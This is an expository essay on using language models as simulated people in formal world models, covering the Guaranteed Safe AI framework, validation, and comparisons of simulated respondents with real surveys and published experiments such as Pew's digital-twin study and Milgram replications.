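# Language models as simulated people inside formal world models

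## Why a formal world model needs people in it, and how a language model can supply them

A world model is a description of how some part of the world changes, and people use it to work out what would happen if they took some action. It is formal if its authors wrote it in equations, logic or code with a defined meaning, so that somebody else can check claims about it. A set of equations for the spread of measles is a formal world model, and so is a simulated stock exchange. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, write the core of any such model as a single function:

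s(t+1) = T(s(t), u(t))

Here s(t) is the state of the world at time t, u(t) is an intervention or a shock from outside, and T is the rule that gives the next state.

A model of the solar system can leave people out of T because their expectations don't affect how planets move. In an economy, households, firms and banks determine prices by acting on their beliefs, and the new prices then change those beliefs. The T of an economy therefore has to contain a rule for each person that takes their situation and beliefs and returns an action. Han and colleagues write this rule as π. The rest of the model (the accounts, the way the market clears, the law) takes those actions and computes the next state. π is a submodel, meaning a part with defined inputs and outputs, and the difficulty is deciding what to put in it.

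Epidemics raise the same problem. For most of the twentieth century, epidemiologists treated behaviour as a fixed parameter, such as a constant transmission rate, as Breban and Vardavas (2026) note in *Modeling the impact of human behavior on infectious disease epidemiology*. The practice has persisted, and a review cited in *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (2025) found that only 38% of models attempted to include human behaviour.

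Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, measured what the omission costs. They fitted models to COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia between March and July 2020. One model kept the transmission rate at a constant β₀. Three others let it fall as deaths rose, for example as

β(t) = β₀ · exp(−ζ · δI(t))

where δI(t) is the number of deaths per day and ζ is how strongly the population reacts to them. With ζ at 0.05, ten deaths a day cut transmission to about 61% of its starting value, and fifty cut it to about 8%. The reacting models fitted the data better in at least 18 of the 20 places. The constant model, meanwhile, went wrong in two directions at once: it made the virus look less contagious than the other models did, and yet it predicted more infections in total. With contacts constant, the death curve can only turn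 downward when few people are left to infect, so the fitted model has to infect a great many of them.

A model of how an AI system will affect the world needs to include people. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that a robot's world model must also predict how people will react, because they change what they do in response to the robot's path. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that a world model meant to veto an AI system's harmful outputs must forecast the human social world as well as the physical one, because many of the unforeseen consequences will be social.

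### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed plan for using world models this way. Testing an AI system can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain, so the paper proposes a quantitative guarantee instead. The plan has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. At best the guarantee is a formal proof, and failing that it may be a bound on the probability of a violation.

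A safety proof holds only "relative to the world model". Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose world model has to cover the car's own components, the weather, the other things on the road, and human beings with their preferences and objectives. A proof that the car is safe among modeled drivers is useful only to the extent that those drivers behave like real ones. The same researchers note elsewhere that real drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them.

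They place the ways of getting a world model on a scale, according to how much safety each would give if it worked:

- **Level 0:** there is no world model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the code.
- **Level 1:** the world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- **Level 2:** a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models (models that state what causes what, and with what probability). People test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made.
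- **Level 3:** the world model consists of one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited, whether or not machine learning helped to write them.
- **Level 4:** the world model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound simplification of the fundamental laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** there is again no world model, this time because the safety specification has to hold in every possible world.

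A language model that plays a person is, on its own, a Level 1 model. It may produce plausible behaviour, but nobody can tell from the model why it does so. The other parts of the world model can still be at higher levels, because Dalrymple and colleagues allow a single system to mix levels, with stronger models of its engineered parts and weaker ones of its interactions with society. For example, a world model can include both a black-box submodel of the drivers and an audited model of the brakes.

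Why not write an auditable model of the drivers as well? Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can. They call it dubious to presuppose a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and they remark that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. In some cases, then, a modeller may have to give up some accuracy to keep the model readable, or the reverse. (Their own suggestion is to list the behaviours a person might show, without probabilities, and to demand a proof that holds for all of them.)

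Worden would keep neural networks out of the world model. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin, and that passes 120 tests. He argues that we would still know nothing about its other answers, because no theory of the table connects them to the ones we checked. He thinks the same is true of a neural network with billions of connection weights. That seems too strong statistically. If the 120 tests were a random sample of the questions the program will face, passing them all puts the error rate below about 2.5%, with 95% confidence. Worden does have a point about new kinds of questions, which a world model exists largely to answer. But his preferred alternative, a readable theory of social life, is not readily available. He concedes that social theories have fuzzy boundaries and mostly do not claim to predict what people will do.

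### Older ways of writing a person into a model

Modellers have been putting artificial people into formal models for decades, often in agent-based models, which are simulations where many individual agents follow local rules and the overall pattern comes from their interaction. The simplest agents follow a fixed rule. In Thomas Schelling's model of housing, agents move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and even mild preferences are enough to produce segregation. In Sugarscape, agents forage over a landscape of resources, and inequality of wealth grows. *SocioVerse2* (2026) cites both among the classic models it uses as a yardstick for language-model versions. In finance, models that mix traders who follow price trends with traders who buy on underlying value reproduce two features of real markets, frequent extreme price changes and clusters of turbulent days (*Behavioral Consistency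 Validation for LLM Agents*, 2026).

A utility function gives the modeller more flexibility. It assigns a number to each option, and the simulated person takes the option with the highest number. Real people choose less consistently, so random utility theory adds a random term to each number, which makes the choice probabilistic. In the logit, a standard version, the probability of choosing option a is exp(V(a)) divided by the sum of exp(V(b)) over all the options b, where V is the part of the utility that the modeller can write down.

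The modeller can also start from data, choosing the form of an equation and fitting its coefficients to observations, as Pant and colleagues did with ζ. Engineers have done something similar for drivers with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from people's actions the reward they seem to be pursuing. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) point out in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that the result is limited by the amount and quality of the data, and by which features of the situation the designer thought to code by hand.

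Rules and utility functions share that second weakness. The modeller has to decide in advance what can matter to the person. In Pant's equation, the public responds only to deaths. A rumour about the hospitals or a muddled announcement from the mayor cannot change the public's behaviour, because the equation has no term for either. A language model can take anything that can be written in a sentence as input, and this makes it attractive as a submodel more than any proven accuracy does.

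*Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), a review by simulation researchers, describes the tradeoff between rule-based agents and language models. Rule-based agents let a reader inspect the logic of a decision and vary one assumption at a time. Language models can produce plausible behaviour in situations the modeller never fully specified, but they are black boxes and lack consistent internal logic or goals. Researchers have mostly accepted this tradeoff. Of the 22 studies the reviewers coded, 20 used language models in building the simulation itself, chiefly to make agents reason, decide or talk.

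### One call to a simulated person

Han and colleagues outline a small currency market in which a household has 1,000 units of cash and no foreign currency. The exchange rate is 1.00, and the household can buy foreign currency, sell it or hold. Suppose a language model makes the household's decisions.

The first step is to turn the state into text. A template selects what this household can see (the exchange rate, the volume of trade, and its own cash and currency), puts those numbers into sentences, and lists the allowed actions after them. The simulated household cannot react to anything the template leaves out.

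The next part of the prompt is the persona, which describes the person. It may be a few demographic facts or a long interview, and programmers tend to add instructions on how to play the part. In *Modeling realistic human behavior using generative agents in a multimodal transport system* (2025), which simulates travel in Toulouse, the prompt instructs the language model that it is a real person and does not know it is a simulation. The model must also say it does not know anything the persona is unlikely to know, and it should make mistakes, forget things and be nasty when that is in character.

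The language model then generates a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every possible option, and the program draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Another, top-p, limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The simulations in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) mostly used a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.95. Other researchers use a temperature of 1.0, which makes the same persona's replies less predictable.

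Last, a parser has to turn the reply into an allowed action. For example, "I'd put a little into dollars, just in case" must become *buy*, with an amount. The formal model then checks the action against its constraints. In Han's market, it rejects and logs any purchase the household cannot afford. Some replies fit no action, so the programmer has to decide how to handle them. In *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), which describes simulated clients for counselling sessions, the program uses the most probable action for that type of client. This is sensible, but every garbled reply then makes that action seem slightly more common than it is.

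The formal model then clears the market, updates the accounts and calculates a new exchange rate, which goes into the text for the next round. An odd reply can therefore affect later rounds. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes how the output of one language model call becomes an action, a message or a memory that enters later interactions.

### The simulated person as a response distribution

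Make the same call twice and the action may differ. So it should, because people are like that too. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, give everyday cases: the same person picks a different dish from the same menu on another day, or answers a survey question differently the second time. One observed answer is a single draw, and what a simulation ought to reproduce is the response distribution behind it, the probability of each allowed action given the situation and the person:

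P(action | state, persona)

For the household, this is three numbers that add up to 1, say 0.2 for buying, 0.1 for selling and 0.7 for holding. In the formal model, the simulated person is that distribution. The probability of buying is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that the parser turns into *buy*. Nobody computes this sum directly, but it can be estimated by making the call many times and counting. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) shows this on a large scale with display adverts. Each prompt asks whether a persona would click on an advert, and the model (a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, at temperature 1.0) returns a yes or a no. Averaging the 974,423 simulated decisions in each experimental condition gives click rates.

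The real person also has a response distribution, but the same situation rarely occurs twice, so researchers usually observe only one response.

The probabilities in P(action | state, persona) also depend on the wording of the prompt, the version of the language model, the sampling settings and the parser, which the notation leaves out. All of these are therefore part of the definition of the simulated person.

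The choice of language model alone makes a large difference to how simulated people behave. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, put survey questions to eleven models without any persona and compared the answers with those of real respondents using total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, so it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. On party preference, the distance was 0.27 for one Qwen3 model and 0.72 for another. A persona may have less influence than the model. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a simulated social network and swapped the language models behind the personas. When the network used four models, an agent's model accounted for 31.7% of the variation in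 how many comments its posts received, and its persona for 5.6%. The personas came from a network of AI agents, not from human beings, so the exact split may not apply to simulated people.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the results greatly. Downes (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt a published simulation of a naming game, in which agents have to settle on a shared convention. The original paper has the language model answer as an outside observer, not as a player, but states this where it is easy to overlook. Leaving out that instruction raised the share of runs that ended on the convention the agents individually favoured from 0.35 to 1.00. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), the choice of model and small paraphrases of the role-setting instruction affected whether simulations reproduced known effects, while the number of simulated people and the amount of background information did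 not. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* that companies that host language models do not guarantee identical output even when the temperature is set to zero.

All this would be manageable if researchers wrote out the definition of the simulated person. Downes reviewed 28 published simulations and found that none fully specified its main call to the language model, so readers can't tell exactly which simulated person was used.

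### Validation and verification

Verification means showing that a model has a stated property. In the usual procedure, as Seshia and colleagues describe it, a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment (which often includes the people) and a property. It returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample if the answer is no. Validation means checking that the model matches the part of the world it describes. A verifier cannot do this because it works only from the models it receives.

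Djaffal and colleagues had five language models write 135 formal world models of nine simple games. Of these, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, which checked among other things that the world models would run and that their probabilities were consistent. Only 28 had exactly the same structure as the researchers' reference models. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because a world model can fail this comparison just for splitting one state into two. Even so, passing the audit did not show that a world model described the right game.

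Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that relates validation to verification. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that a property holds in it for n steps. Then we should believe that the property will hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the same proof over 100 steps, an ε of one in a thousand gives about 90%, and an ε of one in a hundred gives about 37%. Once the model includes simulated people, inaccuracies in how they are simulated count towards ε.

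So the evidence has to show how closely the response distribution of a simulated person matches that of a real one, and whether the match survives an intervention. A simulated public that goes out as often as the real one in an ordinary week may still stay at home too readily, or not readily enough, when the government closes the schools. Even a submodel that does well on both counts could be opaque inside an otherwise readable model. That leaves open whether anyone can still understand why the whole model behaves as it does, and whether a verifier can prove anything about it.

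## Comparisons with surveys of real people

Researchers can check simulated people by giving them a survey that real people have already taken. They write a persona for each respondent, have a language model answer the questions as that persona, and compare the percentages of real and simulated people who gave each answer.

### Silicon samples

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-3's answers with those of real survey respondents. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continued whatever text it received, so the researchers wrote a short first-person backstory for each respondent and ended it where the answer should come. One backstory described a young, upper-class white man who was conservative and a strong Republican, and it stopped just before he listed four words for people who support the Democratic Party. GPT-3 supplied "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist"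 and "Atheist".

The backstories also deal with a sampling problem. People who write on the internet do not represent the electorate, so a language model trained on their writing won't either. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the mix of people from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a national survey, and used GPT-3 only for how each kind of person votes:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B)

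Here V is a vote, B is a backstory, P(B) is how common that backstory is in the ANES, and the sum runs over all backstories. P(V | B) is the response distribution of a simulated voter. The researchers called the result a silicon sample.

The quality of a silicon sample depends on its P(V | B). It needs what Argyle and colleagues called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output mirror those in real groups of people. They did not mean that the model could simulate a particular individual. They proposed four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from human text, and they should be able to guess the backstory from it. The text should follow naturally from the backstory. Ideas, demographics and behaviour should be related in the silicon sample as they are in human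 data.

Argyle and colleagues set no pass mark for any of these. To test whether readers could tell GPT-3's word lists from those written by humans, they showed 2,873 people a total of 7,675 lists. The readers judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be human work. After two more studies, on votes and on other survey answers, they concluded that researchers of US politics could confidently try out hypotheses on a silicon sample before paying for human subjects.

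A list of four words can pass for human even if the proportions in the whole sample are wrong. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) examined those proportions in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) play 7,530 ANES respondents, 30 times each, and rate feelings towards groups such as Muslims, liberals and the Republican Party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the groups ranked in largely the same order.

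The simulated answers varied too little, though, and were often related to respondents' characteristics in the wrong way. When the researchers predicted the ratings from variables such as age, race and party, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data. Of those, 32% had the opposite sign, so a variable that predicted warmer ratings from real people predicted colder ones from simulated people, or the reverse.

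Bisbee and colleagues show how this could mislead a researcher planning a real survey. Suppose she wants to detect whether each party's supporters have become more hostile to the other party since 2012. The number of people she needs grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the change. In the ANES, the change is 7.8 points and the standard deviation is 31.4, so she needs 129 people for an 80% chance of detecting the change. In ChatGPT's answers, the change is 12.5 and the standard deviation is 16.1, so she would conclude that she needs only 16. With 16 real people, her chance of detecting the change would be roughly 15%.

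The results also shifted with the prompt's wording and the date it was run. Leaving politics out of the persona greatly increased the errors on politically charged groups. Changing "You are" to "I am" made the simulated public less polarised but less accurate overall. The researchers ran one prompt in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated the model between the June and July runs. June's scores were close to April's, but answers that scored 20 in April averaged about 34 in July.

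These problems persist in newer language models. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and reported weak results for subgroups and severe sensitivity to prompt wording. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a fast and a slow method with GPT 5.4, and both produced samples that diverged meaningfully from human ones. The analyst's choices also affect the results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) highlights four: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, how much demographic information to give, and how to present the answer scale. With three options for each, a single survey can yield 81 different silicon samples.

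### The Pew Research Center study

Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, ran a much larger test for Pew Research Center. They took three surveys that Pew had given to its panel of randomly selected US adults in January, March and April 2026, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answer them as each panelist's digital twin, a simulated person with that panelist's characteristics. There were 6,700 twins for the January survey, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April.

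The personas were far more detailed than the ones Argyle or Bisbee used. They covered the usual demographics, plus county of residence, religious attendance, union membership, and whether and how the person voted in 2022 and 2024. Pew Research Center added 71 answers the panelist had given in a 2025 survey on political values, including ones about trust in other people, transgender athletes and cuts to Social Security. In the role of a social scientist, GPT-5.1 then wrote notes on what each panelist's profile implied, which also went into the prompt. Each twin answered one question at a time, in the same order and language as its panelist, with access to its own earlier answers.

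Some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others. Pollsters correct for this by giving each respondent a weight, which is roughly the number of adults that the respondent represents. They estimate the share of the public that would give an answer by dividing the total weight of the respondents who gave it by the total weight of all respondents. Pew weighted its twins the same way. Each twin had a human counterpart in the sample, so a gap between the two polls must come mainly from how the twins answered.

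Over nearly 300 questions, the average error was 12.4 percentage points, while sampling error in polls of this size is only a few points. The error was over 15 points on 28% of the questions. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the same study, reports average errors of 16.1 points for Republicans and 15.1 for Black adults.

The question on abortion shows what such an error consists of. Pew had GPT-5.1 play the January twins as well, so there are two simulated publics to compare with the real one (all figures are percentages):

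| Abortion should be | US adults | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| legal in all cases | 23 | 13 | 16 |
| legal in most cases | 37 | 49 | 32 |
| illegal in most cases | 28 | 37 | 49 |
| illegal in all cases | 11 | 0 | 4 |

Across the four answers, Opus 4.6 is off by 10, 12, 9 and 11 points, an average of 10.5, and GPT-5.1 is off by 7, 5, 21 and 7, an average of 10. The total variation distance (half the sum of the gaps) is 0.21 for Opus 4.6 and 0.20 for GPT-5.1, so about a fifth of the twins would have to change their answer to match the real poll. If the question had only two possible answers, an average error of 10 points would mean that only a tenth of them would have to change. Averaging the error over many questions therefore understates the mismatch on questions with many possible answers.

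The two models score almost the same, but their twins differ in their views on abortion. Six in ten American adults want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, compared with 62% of the Opus twins and 48% of the GPT-5.1 twins. Almost none of the Opus twins would ban abortion outright, although one in nine real adults would. A formal model of abortion politics that used the Opus twins as a submodel would be missing many of the people most likely to campaign.

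Over the whole January survey, the average error was 11.4 points with Opus 4.6 and 13.3 with GPT-5.1. Neither model was better on any particular kind of question, and they got almost entirely different questions nearly right, according to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026). For example, 69% of adults were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, while Opus 4.6 gave 70% and GPT-5.1 gave 100%. When asked whether the country's big problems have clear solutions, 56% of adults agreed, compared with 57% for GPT-5.1 and 25% for Opus 4.6. Among real Republicans, 74% approved of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Opus 4.6 gave 85%, but most of GPT-5.1's simulated Republicans disliked him.

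Some of this comes from how the models use a scale. Whatever the question was about, GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends ("extremely", "not at all") and Opus 4.6 tended to choose the middle ("somewhat", "about right"). A modeller who swapped one model for the other would get a simulated public with stronger or weaker opinions without changing any assumption about people.

### The missing answers

Pew Research Center found that 47% of the questions in the simulated surveys had at least one answer that no twin chose, whereas in the human surveys somebody chose every answer. Two thirds of the simulated questions had an answer with less than 1% support, compared with 1% of the human questions.

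The effect is strongest on questions where the language model assigns nearly everybody the same likely answer. Asked whether the United States or China benefits more from their trade, 98% of the twins chose China, compared with 42% of real adults. The other adults were divided between the United States, both countries equally and "not sure". The effect also appeared in questions about the twins' own lives, which have no single correct answer. Among real adults, 39% sleep five or six hours a night, 54% seven to nine, and 7% less or more than that. All the twins gave one of the two middle answers, splitting 69 to 31 between them.

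The twins also expressed uncertainty too rarely on opinion questions. When "not sure" was an option, people chose it 16% of the time and twins 4%, although the prompt told the twins that it was realistic not to know things. On thirteen knowledge questions about subjects such as NATO and the US Constitution, people got about half right and the twins about 80%. Pew Research Center reports that when a twin did not give the right answer, it nearly always chose "not sure". These twins would therefore hardly ever simulate someone acting on a false belief, which real people often do.

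Missing rare responses matters more in a formal model than in a poll. An action that no simulated person chooses cannot happen in the simulation, however long it runs. For example, if a bank run starts with the few customers who panic early, a simulated public without those customers will make the bank look safe.

Pew acknowledges that asking a language model directly for the share of the public that holds a view generally gives more accurate national percentages than adding up simulated individuals' answers. But a simulation needs individuals, who differ from one another and act one at a time. Pew also notes that newer models may have smaller errors.

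### The product surveys

The best-known favourable result comes from marketing. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal et al., 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy proposed personal care products. Most of the researchers work for PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and two work for Colgate-Palmolive. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash play the respondents, giving each persona demographic details such as age, gender and income.

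When the researchers asked for a number from 1 to 5, the models nearly always replied 3, while most real people had answered 4 or 5. So the researchers had the simulated customer reply in a sentence, then converted it into a rating. They wrote a reference sentence for each of the five ratings and used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, to measure how similar the reply was to each one. Suppose the similarities to the sentences for 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.60. Subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10. Dividing these by their total converts the single reply into a distribution over the five ratings, with probabilities of 0%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 33%.

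This raised the average match score with GPT-4o from 0.26 to 0.88. To calculate the score, the researchers compared the shares of real and simulated people who gave each rating or a lower one, then subtracted the largest gap from 1.

That looks much better than Pew's results, partly because it uses a different measure. On that measure, Pew's abortion question scores 0.89 with Opus 4.6 and 0.88 with GPT-5.1, which got the majority view wrong.

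The study became well known for reaching 90% of human test–retest reliability. This figure measures how closely the simulated panels matched the real panels' ranking of the products, not how many simulated customers answered correctly or how well the products sold. Maier and colleagues averaged each product's ratings and calculated the correlation between the real and simulated averages across the 57 products. Real panels do not agree perfectly with each other either, so the researchers also split each panel at random into two halves and correlated those, repeating the split 2,000 times. The score is the correlation between simulated and real panels divided by the correlation between human halves. If two halves of the human panel correlate at 0.80, and the simulated panel correlates with a human half at 0.72, the score is 90%.

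A simulation could score somewhat higher than the correlation between two human halves, which the researchers treat as the maximum. Each half has only 75 to 200 people, so its averages contain random noise that a simulation's need not have. If the halves correlate at 0.80, a simulated panel that gave the true average for every product would correlate with either of them at √0.80, or about 0.89, and score 112%. A score of 90% is therefore further from perfect than it looks. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the plain correlation for GPT-4o as 0.724, which means that the simulated averages account for about half of the variation between products. That is still useful to a company that has 57 ideas and can afford to test ten. A conventional machine-learning model trained on half of the surveys did worse, scoring 65% on the rest.

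In a further experiment, the researchers removed the demographic details from the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The distribution of answers matched the human one even better (0.91), and the average rating was exactly right, but the score for ranking fell from 92% to 50%. Without a persona, the model rated nearly everything highly, as real customers do, but its ratings depended much less on the product. Simulated respondents can therefore reproduce the overall mix of human answers and still respond poorly to what they are judging.

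The 57 surveys are not a fully independent test of the method, because the researchers adjusted its reference sentences by hand to suit them. The researchers warn that the approach may fail for products that people have not discussed much online. The method reproduced differences by age and income better than those by gender, region or ethnicity.

Popular AI describes a 2026 study by the Nürnberg Institute for Market Decisions in which simulated and real consumers agreed on about 79% of brand choices, although the simulated consumers' answers were too favourable to the brands and varied too little. Kinzinger (2026) built simulated twins of respondents to a German household survey and reached 78.8% accuracy on answers withheld from the twins. How good that is depends on the questions, because if three quarters of people give the same answer, always guessing it scores 75%. *Answering the persona,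 not the person* (2026) cites a result for the European Social Survey in which naming the country in the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

I would not call the marketing and polling results contradictory, since they mostly measure different things.

 

### What a matching survey leaves open

Simulated people reproduce rankings more accurately than numerical values. ChatGPT put the groups in Bisbee's survey in largely the right order but understated how much people differ, and the simulated customers could rank products although their average ratings were far more spread out than the real ones. Ranking may be enough for a modeller who only wants to know which of two leaflets people prefer, but not for an epidemic model, whose result depends on how many people stay at home.

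A survey comparison also needs questions with known answers, and those are often the easy ones. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a simulated poll came within 2.1 points of a real one on approval of President Trump, which pollsters measure constantly, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With real people, a sample ten times as large cuts the random error by about two thirds, so nearly all of the error in the simulated poll must be bias, which simulating more people won't remove.

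Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and has an interest in the outcome. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* also tested simulated polls on 14 Senate races in November 2026, whose results nobody could have looked up in advance. The simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (a root-mean-square average, which counts large misses more heavily), while averages of real polls missed by 6.4. That difference is fairly small, and real polls are easier to beat in a year when they do badly.

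Most of these studies compare what simulated people say with what real people say. Election results are an exception, since they record what people did. Respondents in the product surveys did not have to pay for the toothpaste they were asked about. A household in a simulated currency market has to buy or sell, and even a perfect match on a questionnaire about saving would not show that it does so at the right time.

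A match at one time also doesn't establish that simulated people will change their minds when real ones do. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) reports that its twins gave Trump 46% approval in both January and April 2026. Pew's panel of real people gave him 37% in January and 34% in April, and his approval had fallen most among Republicans since early 2025. In February 2025, 47% of real adults had approved of him, so the twins would have been off by one point if Pew had compared them with that poll. The twins overstated Republican support for the strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 (93%, against 67% of real Republicans) but understated Republican acceptance of face coverings for immigration officers (35% against 67%), so no single correction for partisanship would fix both errors.

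## Repeating published experiments with simulated participants

An experiment shows what makes people's answers change, whereas a survey records what they think at one time. Researchers assign people at random to two or more conditions, such as reading a message about vaccines or reading nothing, and compare the average responses. The difference is the treatment effect. To repeat an experiment with simulated participants, researchers put the text of each condition into a prompt, collect the language model's answers and calculate the same difference. A formal model meant to predict the effects of an intervention needs simulated people whose answers reproduce this difference accurately.

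Language models are trained on much of the social science literature, so their training text may contain the result that a simulation of a published experiment is supposed to predict. If a model reproduces the result from memory, the match is little evidence that it can predict the effects of an intervention nobody has tried.

### The early replications

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) repeated four well-known experiments on OpenAI's models. Their simulated participants differed only in title and surname. The researchers adjusted the wording of most prompts until the model reliably gave a usable answer, and only then looked at the results, so that they could not tune a prompt towards the outcome they wanted.

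In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested responder would take any positive amount, but real people often turn down low offers. With a late version of GPT-3, simulated responders nearly always accepted $5 or more and rarely accepted $1 or nothing, much as people do. With smaller models, the size of the offer had little effect on how often responders accepted. The participants' names also had a large effect. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Human studies have found differences between men and women in this game, but not consistently.

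Garden-path sentences are grammatical but mislead the reader, as in "While Anna dressed the baby spat up on the bed". A comma after "dressed" prevents the misreading. Simulated participants, like real ones, had more trouble with sentences without the comma.

The third experiment was Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, published in 1963. An experimenter told participants to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks, which were fake. Of Milgram's 40 participants, 26 (65%) continued to the end, as did 75 of the 100 simulated ones. The human rate is uncertain by about 15 points either way with so few people, so the two results are compatible. In both versions, refusals jumped at 300 volts, when the learner starts pounding on the wall. (One simulated participant escaped by pressing a red stop button that the language model had made up.)

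Milgram's study is so famous that the model's training data almost certainly described it. Aher and colleagues therefore wrote a new scenario, in which participants believe they are testing which voices keep a driver awake, and "submerge" the driver in response to dangerous driving. Again, 75 of the 100 simulated participants continued to the end. This makes it unlikely that the model was only repeating Milgram's text, but the new scenario has the same plot, with 30 steps, a victim who falls silent and an experimenter who urges the participant on. No humans took part in the new scenario, so nobody knows how many would have continued. The researchers' new garden-path sentences are a better test, because the model could not judge them by remembering old ones, and the main pattern held there too.

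The last experiment tested the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many people's combined guesses to be more accurate than most of their individual guesses. Asked for the melting point of aluminium, which is 660°C, real people gave a median answer of 240, and the middle half of their answers spanned 532 degrees. With the newest version of GPT-3, most simulated participants answered exactly 660. They were exactly right on the other nine questions too, including the number of chromosomes in a dog. Aher and colleagues called this "hyper-accuracy distortion". They suspected that it came from extra training to make models more truthful, since the original GPT-3, which lacked that training, gave widely scattered answers.

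Hyper-accuracy is also a memorisation problem, but the model has memorised the facts rather than the experiment. Newer models still have a milder form of it. Pew Research Center's twins, for example, showed more knowledge than the people they simulated.

### A worked example from economics

Economists often work out what *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person with fixed preferences and perfect logic, would do in some situation. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposes using language models in the same way and calls the result *Homo silicus*. The first version used GPT-3, and a 2026 revision uses newer models. Horton advises Anthropic, and all three authors have a financial interest in a company that makes simulation software.

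One of their experiments starts from a survey question published in 1986. A hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. The respondents were all Canadian, and about 82% of them called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the question using six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and four increased prices ($16, $20, $40 and $100). They collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations.

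The left-leaning personas always called the rise to $20 unfair or very unfair. The conservative and libertarian personas were more tolerant, and personas generally judged larger increases less fair. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same, which rarely happens with 100 real people.

The researchers also fitted a straight line to the ratings, which run from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair). Each extra dollar on the price lowered the rating by about 0.006 points, so a price of $100 instead of $16 lowered it by only half a point. Being a socialist instead of a moderate lowered it by 1.4 points. Politics therefore affected the simulated ratings far more than price did. The original survey doesn't show whether this is true of people, because this question had only one price increase and the published results were not broken down by politics.

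To test for memorisation, Horton and colleagues translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten variants, such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday, plus ten "adversarial" variants meant to produce different answers. In every set, left-leaning personas objected more than right-leaning ones, although in translation liberals objected slightly less than moderates. The pattern therefore does not depend on the snow-shovel scenario, but GPT-4 could produce it from a general stereotype of how socialists and libertarians talk about prices, and no real people answered the new questions.

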